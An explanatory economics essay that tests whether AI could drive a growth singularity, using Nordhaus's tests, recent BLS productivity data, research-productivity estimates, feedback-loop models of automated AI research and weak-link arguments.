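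An estimate of σ below one therefore doesn't rule out a singularity, because it can't show whether machines will learn the remaining tasks. Farboodi and colleagues have to assume that they will, and that machine productivity has no upper limit. They base the second assumption on scaling laws, which describe the regular decline in an AI model's errors as its training data increase. They treat productivity as the inverse of the error rate, an assumption they call "substantial". Researchers usually fit scaling laws with a floor below which errors do not fall. With such a floor, machines could still take over every task, but their productivity would level off and growth would settle at a constant rate.

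## Nordhaus's tests and what the data show now

Unlike most predictions of a singularity, Nordhaus's model can be tested against national statistics. If computers are taking over production, capital should earn a growing share of income and computers should make up a growing share of capital, long before growth reaches 20% a year. Nordhaus turned these predictions into six tests and applied them to US data up to about 2015.

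| Test | What a coming singularity implies | Result in the 2017 draft | Time left if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour | Above one | Ambiguous | |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative | |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Positive | About a century |
| Capital relative to output | Rising faster and faster | Negative | |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Positive | Over a century |
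| Productivity outside the computer industry | Accelerating, if statistics miss the gains | Negative | |

The tests changed between versions of the paper. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six tests, which include cheaper capital goods and faster wage growth but leave out σ and mismeasurement. Two of those six were also positive, again with the singularity about a century away, so the choice of tests made little difference to the result. In the 2021 article, Nordhaus again tentatively concluded that the singularity is not near, and wrote that the tests "can give early warning signs".

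### How easily capital replaces labour

The elasticity of substitution matters most in Nordhaus's model, but economists disagree about whether it is above or below one. The studies he reviewed include an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing and another of about 1.25. His own estimates for American businesses from 1948 to 2014 show why the range is so wide. He got 1.08 when he assumed that technology favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 when he allowed it to favour one of them steadily.

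An example with invented numbers shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose capital per worker quadruples over 66 years and capital's share of income rises from 33% to 36%. If technology raised the productivity of both inputs equally, σ must be about 1.09, because capital's share rose even as capital became more plentiful. But σ could also be 0.5 if technology made each worker 4.5 times as productive relative to a machine. Labour, adjusted for productivity, would then have grown more than capital, and capital's share would have risen because capital became relatively scarce. A 4.5-fold gain over 66 years is 2.3% a year, close to the actual growth of output per hour, so the second explanation is quite plausible.

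Young (2025) estimated σ at 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.45, with capital earning a third of income, even unlimited capital would raise output by only 39% if labour and its productivity stayed the same. A σ this low would rule out Nordhaus's route to a singularity, but not the one Farboodi and colleagues describe, which doesn't require σ above one.

Nordhaus also estimated σ for information capital by checking whether each type's share of the capital stock rose as its price fell. For 1929 to 2015, his estimates were above one for both information-processing equipment and intellectual property. For the years since 2000, they were 1.25 for software but 0.6 for computers. These figures compare information capital with other capital, such as buildings and lorries, so they provide little evidence about how easily computers replace people.

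### Productivity growth

Nordhaus found that TFP growth peaked in the 1950s, slowed sharply after 1970 and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. The table shows more recent figures for private businesses outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The last three rows concern the tests on capital.

| Growth, % a year | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2025 |
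|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Output per hour | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Capital relative to output | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Software capital | 13.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 10.6 (to 2024) | |
| Computer capital | 28.6 | 14.4 | 5.8 | 6.1 (to 2024) | |

Productivity has been growing faster than in the weak years after 2007, but no faster than in earlier periods. The quarterly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) extend the record to September 2026. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% on average since 1947.

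Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the latest quarter, the fastest since 2020. But it rose only 2.4% over the full year, so the previous three quarters averaged about 1.6%. The Bureau first estimated 3.6% for the latest quarter, and the revision of 1.3 percentage points is larger than the difference in growth between the two business cycles.

In the same release, productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% over the year. These companies make up about 65% of the economy, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026). Either other businesses did very badly or at least one of the figures is wrong, which is another reason not to infer a trend from a few quarters.

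The timing of the recovery doesn't fit well with AI as its cause. Output per hour grew 0.7 percentage points faster in 2019–25 than in 2007–19. Higher TFP growth contributed 0.4 points and extra capital per hour 0.2, and the rest is rounding. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, TFP grew by 3.9% in 2021, when businesses were reopening after the pandemic and ChatGPT did not yet exist. TFP fell by 1.1% in 2022 and grew by 1.6%, 1.5% and 0.8% in the next three years, so its growth slowed while the use of AI spread. AI may still have helped, since TFP could have grown even more slowly without it.

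Annual TFP growth also varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points over those five years. If that continued, and each year's variation were independent, it would take about 12 years to distinguish a permanent one-point rise in TFP growth from chance with 95% confidence. A jump to 20% would be obvious within a year, but the early part of a gradual acceleration could easily go unnoticed.

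### Capital's share of income

Workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. This is the strongest new evidence for Nordhaus's model. He had found that capital's share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and calculated that it would reach 80% in about 2100. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches that level. If all income that doesn't go to workers counts as capital's, capital's share is now 47.3%. It would reach 80% in about 2096 at Nordhaus's pace, or in about 2061 at twice that pace.

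However, some of that 47.3% comes from certain taxes and the extra profits that companies make when they have few competitors, rather than from a return on machines or buildings. A company that uses its market power to raise prices increases capital's share of income without changing how much capital contributes to production. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7% over the year, so profit margins probably explain part of the recent fall in labour's share.

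Wages don't match Nordhaus's simulation, in which pay grows faster and faster. In the year to September 2026, hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4%. Weaker bargaining power or machines that are very close substitutes for workers could explain this.

If σ is below one, as Young estimates, more plentiful capital can't explain the rise in capital's share. Automation of new tasks or higher profit margins could, but the income figures alone can't distinguish between them.

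### Computers and software in the capital stock

Nordhaus expected the ratio of quality-adjusted capital to output to rise faster and faster as a singularity approached. His equations instead imply that a fast rise should appear early, well before growth becomes explosive. In those equations, the ratio rises at (1 − α) times the growth rate of effective capital per worker, where α is capital's share. If computers improve by 10% a year, the ratio rises by 10% a year when α is one third and the number of machines grows as fast as output, but by only 5% a year when α reaches 80% and output grows by 20%.

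No such rise has appeared for capital as a whole. Nordhaus found that the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960. The Bureau of Labor Statistics weights each kind of capital by what it would cost to rent, which gives computers more weight. Its ratio rose before 2019, but always slowly, and has since stopped rising.

Information capital alone is a better match for the model, which groups all other inputs with labour. Software capital grew by 10.6% a year from 2019 to 2024, almost 8 percentage points faster than output, which is close to the pace the equations imply. In the 1990s, software outgrew output by 10 points a year and computers by almost 25, but no growth explosion followed because both earned only a small share of income.

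Information capital was still a small share of all capital when Nordhaus tested it, at 6% or 7% according to Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*. That share was rising because of software and research, while the share of computers had started to fall. For information capital's share to rise from 6.5% to 80%, its value would have to grow about 57-fold relative to that of other capital. That would take a century if information capital outgrew the rest by 4% a year, and half a century at 8%. Recent growth in software looks closer to the faster pace, but the Bureau's figures measure quantities, and when prices fall, the value of software grows more slowly than its quantity.

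Some analysts treat software investment as a sign of how fast businesses are adopting AI. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the Bureau does too, and this investment grew by 11.1% a year from 2019 to 2024. It is a weak indicator, because software capital grew faster than that in the 1990s, and its growth of 9.6% in 2024 was below the five-year average. The Bureau's detailed figures end in 2024, so they exclude the spending on AI data centres in the two years since. That spending will probably make this test look more positive. But companies buy chips because they expect AI to be valuable, so a rising share of information capital could reflect those expectations rather than a change in production.

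### Whether the statistics miss the gains

Kurzweil blamed slow productivity growth on bad measurement, and Nordhaus devised a test of that claim. Suppose airlines buy computers that improve much faster than statisticians realize. The airlines would produce more without appearing to use more inputs, so their measured TFP would jump. If this were common, TFP would be accelerating in many industries that use computers. Nordhaus found no such pattern from 1987 to 2014. Only the computer and electronics industry stood out, with TFP growth of 8% a year.

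This check can't detect gains that consumers receive directly, but in 2002 consumers bought only 23% of information technology, and businesses bought the rest. Nordhaus calculated that even if statisticians understated the improvement in consumer technology by 10% a year, they would understate total productivity growth by just 0.025 percentage points. He seems to have misplaced a decimal point, because consumer technology was about 2.5% of GDP, which makes the error 0.25 points. That is large compared with TFP growth of 1% a year, but correcting it would still leave growth far below 20%.

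More recent industry data are also negative. TFP fell in 70 of 86 American manufacturing industries in 2023 and in 65 the year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Factory output is fairly easy to measure, so hidden improvements in the computers that factories use should have shown up in these data. But most factories were barely using AI by 2023. Its first large effects are more likely in software, law and finance, where output is hard to measure and Nordhaus's check is least reliable.

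### Whether the tests would give a warning

Nordhaus expected a singularity to "flash warning signals" because everything in his model changes gradually. Computers become a little more important each year, and this shows up in the statistics. A change that depends on automating the last few tasks might not show up so gradually.

The job described earlier has ten tasks that take an hour each. Suppose that output needs all ten, that machines cost almost nothing once they can do a task, and that they take over one task every decade. Output per hour grows by 1.1% a year in the first decade, 2.3% in the sixth and 7.2% in the ninth. After the tenth, labour no longer limits output. The rise in productivity growth gives some warning of this, but capital's share of income stays close to zero until the last task is automated, because workers' labour is the scarce input, and then jumps to almost all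 of it. Any estimate of σ would also be far below one until the end. If machines took over the last four tasks within two years, productivity would give only about two years' warning.

How much the negative results should count against a singularity therefore depends on how gradual the change would be. One participant in the forum discussion thought the results counted for a lot, because periods of acceleration or stagnation tend to persist. They guessed that recent stagnation delays explosive growth by at least 20 to 40 years compared with a simple extrapolation of long-run history. Tom Davidson, in his 2021 report *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, thought that Nordhaus's evidence made explosive growth by 2050 less likely but said little about later dates. Both views assume that the near future will resemble the recent past. That assumption is reasonable for most economic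 changes, but believers in an intelligence explosion dispute it.

### Detecting acceleration in AI research

An intelligence explosion would begin in AI research, so data on that research might give an earlier warning. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how soon an ideal observer could recognize such an explosion. In its model, progress consists of separate improvements that arrive at random times. The average wait between them stays the same if progress is steady, and shortens with each improvement if progress is accelerating. The observer knows when each improvement arrived, how fast they came at the start and how strong the acceleration would be, and must decide between the two cases with at most a 5% chance of error.

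The table uses estimates from Chan and colleagues of how strongly AI progress could speed up further AI progress, and assumes that capability initially doubles about every four and a half months. If progress were perfectly smooth, capability in the model would reach infinity after about 17 months. The figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

| Effect of each improvement on capability | Improvements needed to decide | Average time until the decision | Average time left before the blow-up |
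|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Small, frequent improvements make acceleration much easier to detect. Each one shortens the next wait only slightly, but the effects accumulate, so the strength of the evidence grows with the cube of the number of improvements. If each improvement speeds up research by an eighth as much, the observer needs only about four times as many. If progress comes in large jumps, the observer sees too few to be sure until the process is nearly over. In the third row, research is already more than ten times faster than at the start by the time the observer can decide.

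Real observers would do worse than the idealized observer because they see only new models and published papers, which are an incomplete record of improvements. They also don't know how fast progress would be without the feedback or when any acceleration began, whereas the idealized observer knows that it began at the start of the record. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that not knowing the initial rate would raise the number of improvements needed to detect acceleration by about 60%. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no test with a fixed number of observations would reliably detect it.

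National statistics would be slower still. The average time to the blow-up in the third row is 19 months, during which the Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish about six quarterly productivity reports and one or two annual TFP reports. These could show an explosion that had already spread to the economy, but would be of little use for detecting one still confined to AI research.

### What interest rates could show

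Financial markets could in principle give an earlier warning, because bond prices depend on what investors expect. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise if investors expected explosive growth. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Expecting an AI catastrophe would have the same effect, since people who don't expect to survive also have less reason to save. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so the economists inferred that investors did not expect either outcome within about 30 years.

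The standard formula for this relationship is

r = ρ + γ × g,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ measures impatience and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is one, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 20% implies 21%. A 30-year bond should therefore yield about 9% if investors are certain that growth will be 2% for 20 years and then 20% for ten. In 2025, American inflation-protected bonds with 30 years to run yielded roughly 2.5%. They had yielded less than zero at the end of 2021, but much of the rise came in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation.

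Nordhaus's forecast that interest rates would fall to zero conflicts with his own equations, so it is a weak objection to this argument. A stronger objection is that bondholders may not share in the growth. Workers who fear that machines will take their jobs might also save more, which would push rates down. Investors could also be wrong about AI.

Even if investors judge the risks correctly, interest rates barely reflect outcomes they consider unlikely. In the example above, a 10% chance of explosive growth after 20 years raises the 30-year yield only from 3.0% to 3.3%, and a 50% chance raises it to 4.8%. The effect is small because investors would value an extra dollar least in a future where everyone is rich, so the possibility of that future has little influence on what they will pay for a bond today. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive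 growth, but a change in government borrowing could easily hide the effect of a 10% chance.

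## Whether automated research can outrun diminishing returns

Productivity statistics and bond prices show no acceleration so far, so the case for a singularity depends mostly on machines taking over research, which has only begun. Real research has diminishing returns, unlike research in Solomonoff's model, where doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress. Growth economists have measured how quickly returns diminish, and some now use those measurements to calculate how much research machines would have to do before growth exploded.

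### The research equation

Economists describe research with a short equation:

growth rate of A = c × S / A^β,

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort, c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth for ever, and a rising number makes growth rise too. Many models of the early 1990s had this property. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the history of the industrialized economies contradicts it, because research effort had grown enormously and growth rates had not.

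Jones's alternative amounts to putting β above zero. Growth then stays constant only if S grows as fast as A^β, which gives

long-run growth of A = growth of S / β.

Under this rule, with β at 3.1, permanently doubling the research staff makes technology only 25% more advanced in the long run than it would have been, and growth returns to its old rate. If the staff stops growing, progress slows. Technology improving by 1% a year today would improve by 0.5% a year after 32 years and 0.25% a year after a century. The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population indefinitely, so in Jones's model long-run growth depends on population growth.

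This is a serious obstacle to a singularity, but it applies to research done by people. If machines supply the effort, S can grow much faster than any population, and a singularity depends on whether S grows fast enough to offset the diminishing returns represented by β.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known measurements of diminishing returns to research. The paper divides research spending by the earnings of college graduates to estimate how many researchers the money could hire, then divides the growth rate by that number to get "research productivity". In the United States, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

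Computer chips show the same pattern. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown 35% a year, but the industry needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to maintain that pace.

| Area | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
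| Corn yields (two measures) | 1969–2009 | −9.9% and −6.2% | 7.2 and 4.5 |
| Cotton yields (two measures) | 1969–2009 | −3.4% and +1.3% | 2.5 and −0.9 |
| Company sales | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the whole economy, but β is much smaller for chips because it measures the decline per unit of progress, and chips have progressed much further. Bloom and colleagues divide the 7% yearly fall in research productivity by the 35% yearly growth in transistor density, which gives 0.2. Each doubling of density therefore cut research productivity by only about 13%, whereas a doubling of technology in the economy as a whole cuts it by almost 90%.

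These figures depend on measuring research output as percentage gains. By this definition, a researcher who adds the same number of bushels per acre every decade is becoming less productive. An OECD review of the evidence notes that many economists don't frame the question this way, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Their definition is the right one for judging a singularity, since steady absolute gains would never produce explosive growth.

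Why research productivity falls is less clear. Companies may be spending more on research that only protects their market position, in which case β overstates how hard it is to make discoveries. Or each generation of researchers may have more to learn before it can contribute, which would fit the rising age at which inventors first patent. Aghion and colleagues note that AI might escape this second problem, because a machine can absorb much more existing knowledge than a person can. But if the easy discoveries are running out, they argue, AI improves the researchers without changing what is left to discover. The measurements can't distinguish between these explanations, so a β estimated from human research may be too high for machines.

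### When more people meant more ideas

Growth accelerated over most of history despite diminishing returns. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained this with a loop in which more people produce more inventions, which in turn support a larger population. The loop works because one person's use of an idea doesn't make it less useful to others.

A 1% improvement in technology can support 3% more people. This follows if land is fixed, output equals A × N^(2/3), where A is technology and N is the number of people, and population always grows until income per person is back at subsistence. Growth then accelerates as long as β is below three, because the number of inventors grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Kremer also found that among societies isolated from one another, those with larger starting populations had faster technological progress and population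 growth.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population estimates. According to Li and colleagues, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. On such a curve, each doubling takes half the time left until the final date. The table compares that rule with the rounded population figures in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note from the organization Forethought.

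| Year | World population | Years to double on the curve | Actual years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 1,013 | 1,100 |
| 1100 | 400 million | 463 | 660 |
| 1760 | 800 million | 133 | 140 |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 63 | 60 |
| 1960 | 3.2 billion | 33 | 40 |
| 2000 | 6.4 billion | 13 | More than 26 |

The forecast held up for a surprisingly long time. In 1987 Umpleby published a piece in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

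Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was* (2019) points to one flaw that was there from the start, which is that people can't do much more than double their numbers in a generation. With generations of 25 years, that limits growth to about 2.8% a year. World population growth peaked below that limit, at around 2% in the 1960s, and then fell because people in richer societies chose to have fewer children. Better technology kept raising output, but families no longer used the extra output to raise more children.

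Machines could restore that link. A company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI researcher, and it has no reason to want fewer copies as it gets richer. Copies also don't take years to grow up, though someone still has to build the chips. Unlike people in Kremer's model, each machine gets more productive as chips and software improve, so the feedback loop could be stronger than the one in his model.

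### Software, chips and everything else

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out how strong the loop has to be to produce explosive growth. Their model has separate research sectors for software, hardware and general technology, plus the production of ordinary goods. Each research sector has its own β, and machines do some share f of the tasks in each sector. How much work machines can do depends on effective compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by their quality and by the efficiency of the software.

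Progress in one sector helps the others in two ways. In the technological loop, better software and chips speed up every kind of automated research, including research on software and chips. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research and more chips.

To see how these effects add up in a simplified calculation, suppose effective compute rises by 1% and the number of human workers and researchers stays the same.

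- Software research effort rises by f_S per cent. Software then improves until the growing difficulty cancels the extra effort, for a total gain of f_S/β_S per cent.
- Chips improve by f_H/β_H per cent for the same reason.
- General technology improves by f_A/β_A per cent. With the extra investment that follows, output gains f_A/((1−α)β_A) per cent, where 1−α is labour's share of income.
- Automated work in producing goods adds another f_Y per cent to output, once investment has caught up.

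If spending on chips rises in line with output, all four gains return as extra effective compute. Growth explodes if the original 1% produces more than another 1%, which is the condition Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derive:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1.

They set β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general technology. The last two values come from Bloom and colleagues, who lowered their estimate for the whole economy slightly in the version published in 2020. With labour's share at two thirds, the four sectors contribute very different amounts.

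| Sector | β | Contribution if machines did everything |
|---|---|---|
| Goods production | | 1 |
| Software research | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.48 |

The total is about 7.5, so automating 13% of the tasks in every sector is enough to reach one. The threshold is 17% if machines work only in software and hardware research, and 20% if they work only in hardware research. An explosion therefore doesn't require machines that can do most tasks.

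General research contributes so little because its β is high. Aghion and colleagues had earlier found, in a model with one kind of research, that growth could explode without full automation. If technology enters production in the usual way, their condition for this is the last term of the formula above. In their example, machines do half of all tasks, but β is only one half. With β at 3.1, even complete automation of general research would not be enough for explosive growth unless labour's share of income fell below about a third.

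The thresholds are low mainly because of computer chips, which account for two thirds of the total. Their β of 0.2 means that a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves chips by about 5%. Chips are the most favourable case in Bloom and colleagues' data apart from one of the two measures for cotton.

### What the six years depend on

In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' simulation, machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Under these assumptions, the left side of the condition is about 1.32. Software contributes 1 and hardware 0.25, so the economic loop adds less than 0.08.

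The condition determines whether growth explodes, but is little help in predicting when. A simplified version of the model, with only the software and hardware loops, illustrates this. Suppose software efficiency initially triples every year, chips improve by 35% a year, the number of chips grows by 3% a year and the human research staff stays constant. Machines again do all the software research and 5% of the hardware research.

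| β for software | β for hardware | Left side of the condition | Time to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 | About 7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 | About 12 years |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.08 | More than 30 years |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.92 | Never |

The short wait depends even more on software than on hardware. When β for software is exactly one, better software adds just enough automated research effort to offset the growing difficulty of improving software further. Any progress in chips then immediately makes software improve faster. When β is 1.2, software progress soon levels off at a pace set by hardware, and the explosion doesn't happen until hardware research speeds up. Estimates of the returns to AI software research fall on both sides of the critical value, so the evidence is compatible with both an explosion in six years and no explosion at all.

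Hardware's β is better measured but still uncertain. Bloom and colleagues counted chip research in several ways. Dividing the growth in research effort under each count by the same 35% growth in transistor density gives a β of 0.14 for their narrowest industry-wide count and 0.39 for Intel alone, so the 20% threshold for hardware research could be anywhere from 14% to 39%. Transistor density may also be the wrong measure of progress. The memory attached to Nvidia's datacentre chips has improved by about 21% a year, and if memory is what limits AI progress, the same growth in research effort implies a β of roughly a third.

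Chip designers also used better and better computers throughout the period. Counting researchers by what they cost leaves out this improvement, because a dollar spent on computing bought far more in 2014 than in 1971. If machines already did 10% of the work and the computing power they used grew by 40% a year, true research effort would have grown by about 10% a year instead of 7%. That would make β 0.29 and raise the threshold for hardware research to 29%. If much of chip research was automated before 2014, β is unlikely to be very low, because progress in chips stayed steady at 35% a year.

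The estimates also come from an industry whose research effort grew by 7% a year for four decades, but in the simulation, software research effort eventually multiplies within months. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplicated work when research expands suddenly than when it expands gradually, so returns during an explosion would probably be worse than in the historical data.

Bottlenecks are a separate problem. The baseline model assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between research tasks, so more of one task can always make up for less of another. Under that assumption, if machines do 5% of the tasks in chip research, a millionfold increase in effective compute doubles total research effort. With an elasticity of one half, even infinite computing power would raise effort by only 11%, because the other 95% of tasks would limit it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that such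 bottlenecks do not overturn their result if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Li and colleagues prove that in their version of the feedback loop, any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents a blow-up. Growth can still accelerate quickly. If each doubling of cumulative effort improves technology by one and a half doublings, and the delay is a year, the growth rate eventually rises by about 50% every year.

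The acceleration would also reach the economy later than it reached AI. With only 5% of tasks automated outside software research, each 1% increase in effective compute eventually adds about 0.07% to output. Effective compute would have to grow around fifteenfold a year to produce 20% economic growth by itself. In the simulation, the intelligence explosion therefore comes first, and output growth would stay fairly ordinary for part of the six years unless machines also took over more of the production of goods.

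### The odds for each loop

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put rough probabilities on three loops, assuming that machines fully automate each one and that nobody deliberately slows progress. Their measure, r, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the research equation above, r is 1/β, and progress accelerates when r is above one. The r values of separate loops add, as the terms in the explosion condition do.

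| Loop | What AI does | Estimated r | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms and data | Around 1 | 50% | |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | About 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, using robots | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The estimate for chip technology starts with an r of about 5, which matches a β of 0.2. Human thinking makes up only about 60% of the inputs to chip research, so the note reduces r to 3. It then doubles r to 6, because better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more of them. It then lowers r to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone.

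An r of 4 is far above the threshold, but the note gives the loop only a 65% chance of accelerating, partly because some experts think current chip technology is approaching physical limits, where past returns would be a poor guide. That uncertainty is a useful check on the later model, which has the same lead author and in which full automation of hardware research produces five times the feedback needed for an explosion.

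Chip production is the most likely to outrun diminishing returns because the argument for it is the simplest. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, which gives an r of one, and any improvement in the robots raises r further. Scarce raw materials could lower r, although innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past. The loop requires robots that can do all the physical work, and current robots are far from being able to.

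If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be over 96%, and adding their strengths together could only raise it. The note's 90% is lower because the same problem could weaken all three. For example, extra intelligence might help little with research that depends on slow experiments. These percentages are judgements from what Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call a rough research note. Regulation and other human choices would lower the true odds. If software's r is above one, it could accelerate years before the other two because it needs no new factories.

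## Weak links: why abundant computation may leave growth slow

Runaway progress in software would make one input to the economy extraordinarily plentiful, but how much richer people became would depend on the inputs that stayed scarce. Aghion and colleagues argue that growth depends less on what people do well than on tasks that are "essential and yet hard to improve", which economists call weak links.

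Conversable Economist explains the weak-link idea using the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. In 1993, Kremer built a theory of economic development partly on this example.

### Steady growth with almost everything automated

Weak links could explain why growth and capital's share of income were both fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, even though machines kept taking over tasks. Aghion and colleagues show this by setting the elasticity of substitution (σ) below one. Automation then raises capital's share by giving machines more of the tasks, but it also lowers the share by making their output cheaper. Because people still need everything else, they spend a smaller part of their income on what machines make. In one example, machines take over a constant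 fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People eventually do almost none of the tasks, but they still earn about two thirds of all income, and the economy grows at a steady rate.

This growth comes from workers concentrating on fewer tasks. When machines take over half of the human tasks, the same workers can put twice as much labour into each remaining task, and those tasks were limiting output. Machines also have to cover more tasks than before. Automation in this model therefore has the same effect as making workers more productive and capital a little scarcer.

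The example shows only that growth can stay steady under near-complete automation. Aghion and colleagues chose a pace of automation that produces this result, and they acknowledge that economists don't know enough to say what pace to assume.

### What infinite productivity is worth

A short calculation shows how much weak links can matter. Suppose output, Y, depends on many tasks, with X the amount of each task that gets done and a its importance:

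Y^((σ−1)/σ) = the sum of a × X^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks.

In a competitive economy, each task's term in this sum, divided by the total, equals the task's share of spending. Now let machines become infinitely productive at a group of tasks that together receive a share s of spending. If σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so these tasks' terms fall to zero and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old value. Solving for output gives

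new output / old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 0.5, this is simply 1/(1 − s). The table gives new output as a multiple of old output.

| Share of spending on the tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

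Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. With σ at 0.5, an infinite supply of perfect software would raise output by only 2%. Infinite productivity in half of the economy would double output, and in 99% of it would multiply output by 100. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last few percent of the economy. Raising the share from 99% to 99.5% would double output again, as the first 50% did.

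Charles Jones has applied this formula to cognitive work. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that cognitive work earns a third of national income and that σ is 0.3, which implies a gain of 19% (the paper prints 18%). According to Conversable Economist, the published version of Jones's essay also gives a gain of 19%, but with cognitive work making up half of the economy's inputs. That larger share gives the same gain only if σ is lower, at about 0.2.

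Jones and Tonetti support a low σ with evidence from computers. Information technology's share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power kept growing enormously. We would expect this pattern when σ is below one, because computers became plentiful faster than people found new uses for them. But the share also depends on which tasks computers do, so it could rise with the same σ if AI lets computers take over many new tasks.

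The formula also leaves out how the economy would adjust. Suppose cognitive work, physical work and capital each earn a third of income, and σ is 0.3. Free cognitive work raises output by 19% if nothing else changes. If the people who used to do that work all moved into physical work and did it as well as the people already there, output would rise by 48% instead. If investment then restored the old ratio of capital to output, output would be 2.7 times its original level. Spread over 20 years, that increase would add about 5% a year to growth. Former office workers would probably be worse than experienced electricians at first, so these later figures are upper estimates, but the 19% is still closer to a minimum than a forecast.

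Jones adds that weak links, which delay the benefits of AI, may also make its dangers arrive sooner. With σ at 0.5, perfecting a task that receives 2% of spending raises output by 2%. Cutting the amount of that task by 90% lowers output by 15%, and cutting it by 99% lowers output by two thirds. One of his examples of such a danger is a person using AI to hack the financial system.

### Estimates for the next ten years

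Some economists estimate AI's near-term effect on productivity more simply, by multiplying the share of spending on the tasks AI affects by the average percentage saving on those tasks. If AI made 5% of spending 15% cheaper over a decade, productivity would end up 0.75% higher, a gain of less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

In 2024, Acemoglu estimated a gain of about that size, according to Jones and Tonetti. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year. A gain that large would require, for example, a 28% saving on a quarter of all spending. American TFP growth has averaged about 1% a year since 2019, so an extra 0.7 points would be a big improvement by historical standards, but far from explosive growth.

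This method works well only for small savings. If software became a thousand times more productive and kept its 2% share of spending, output would rise by 15%. If σ were 0.5, however, software's share would shrink as it got cheaper, and the gain could never exceed 2%.

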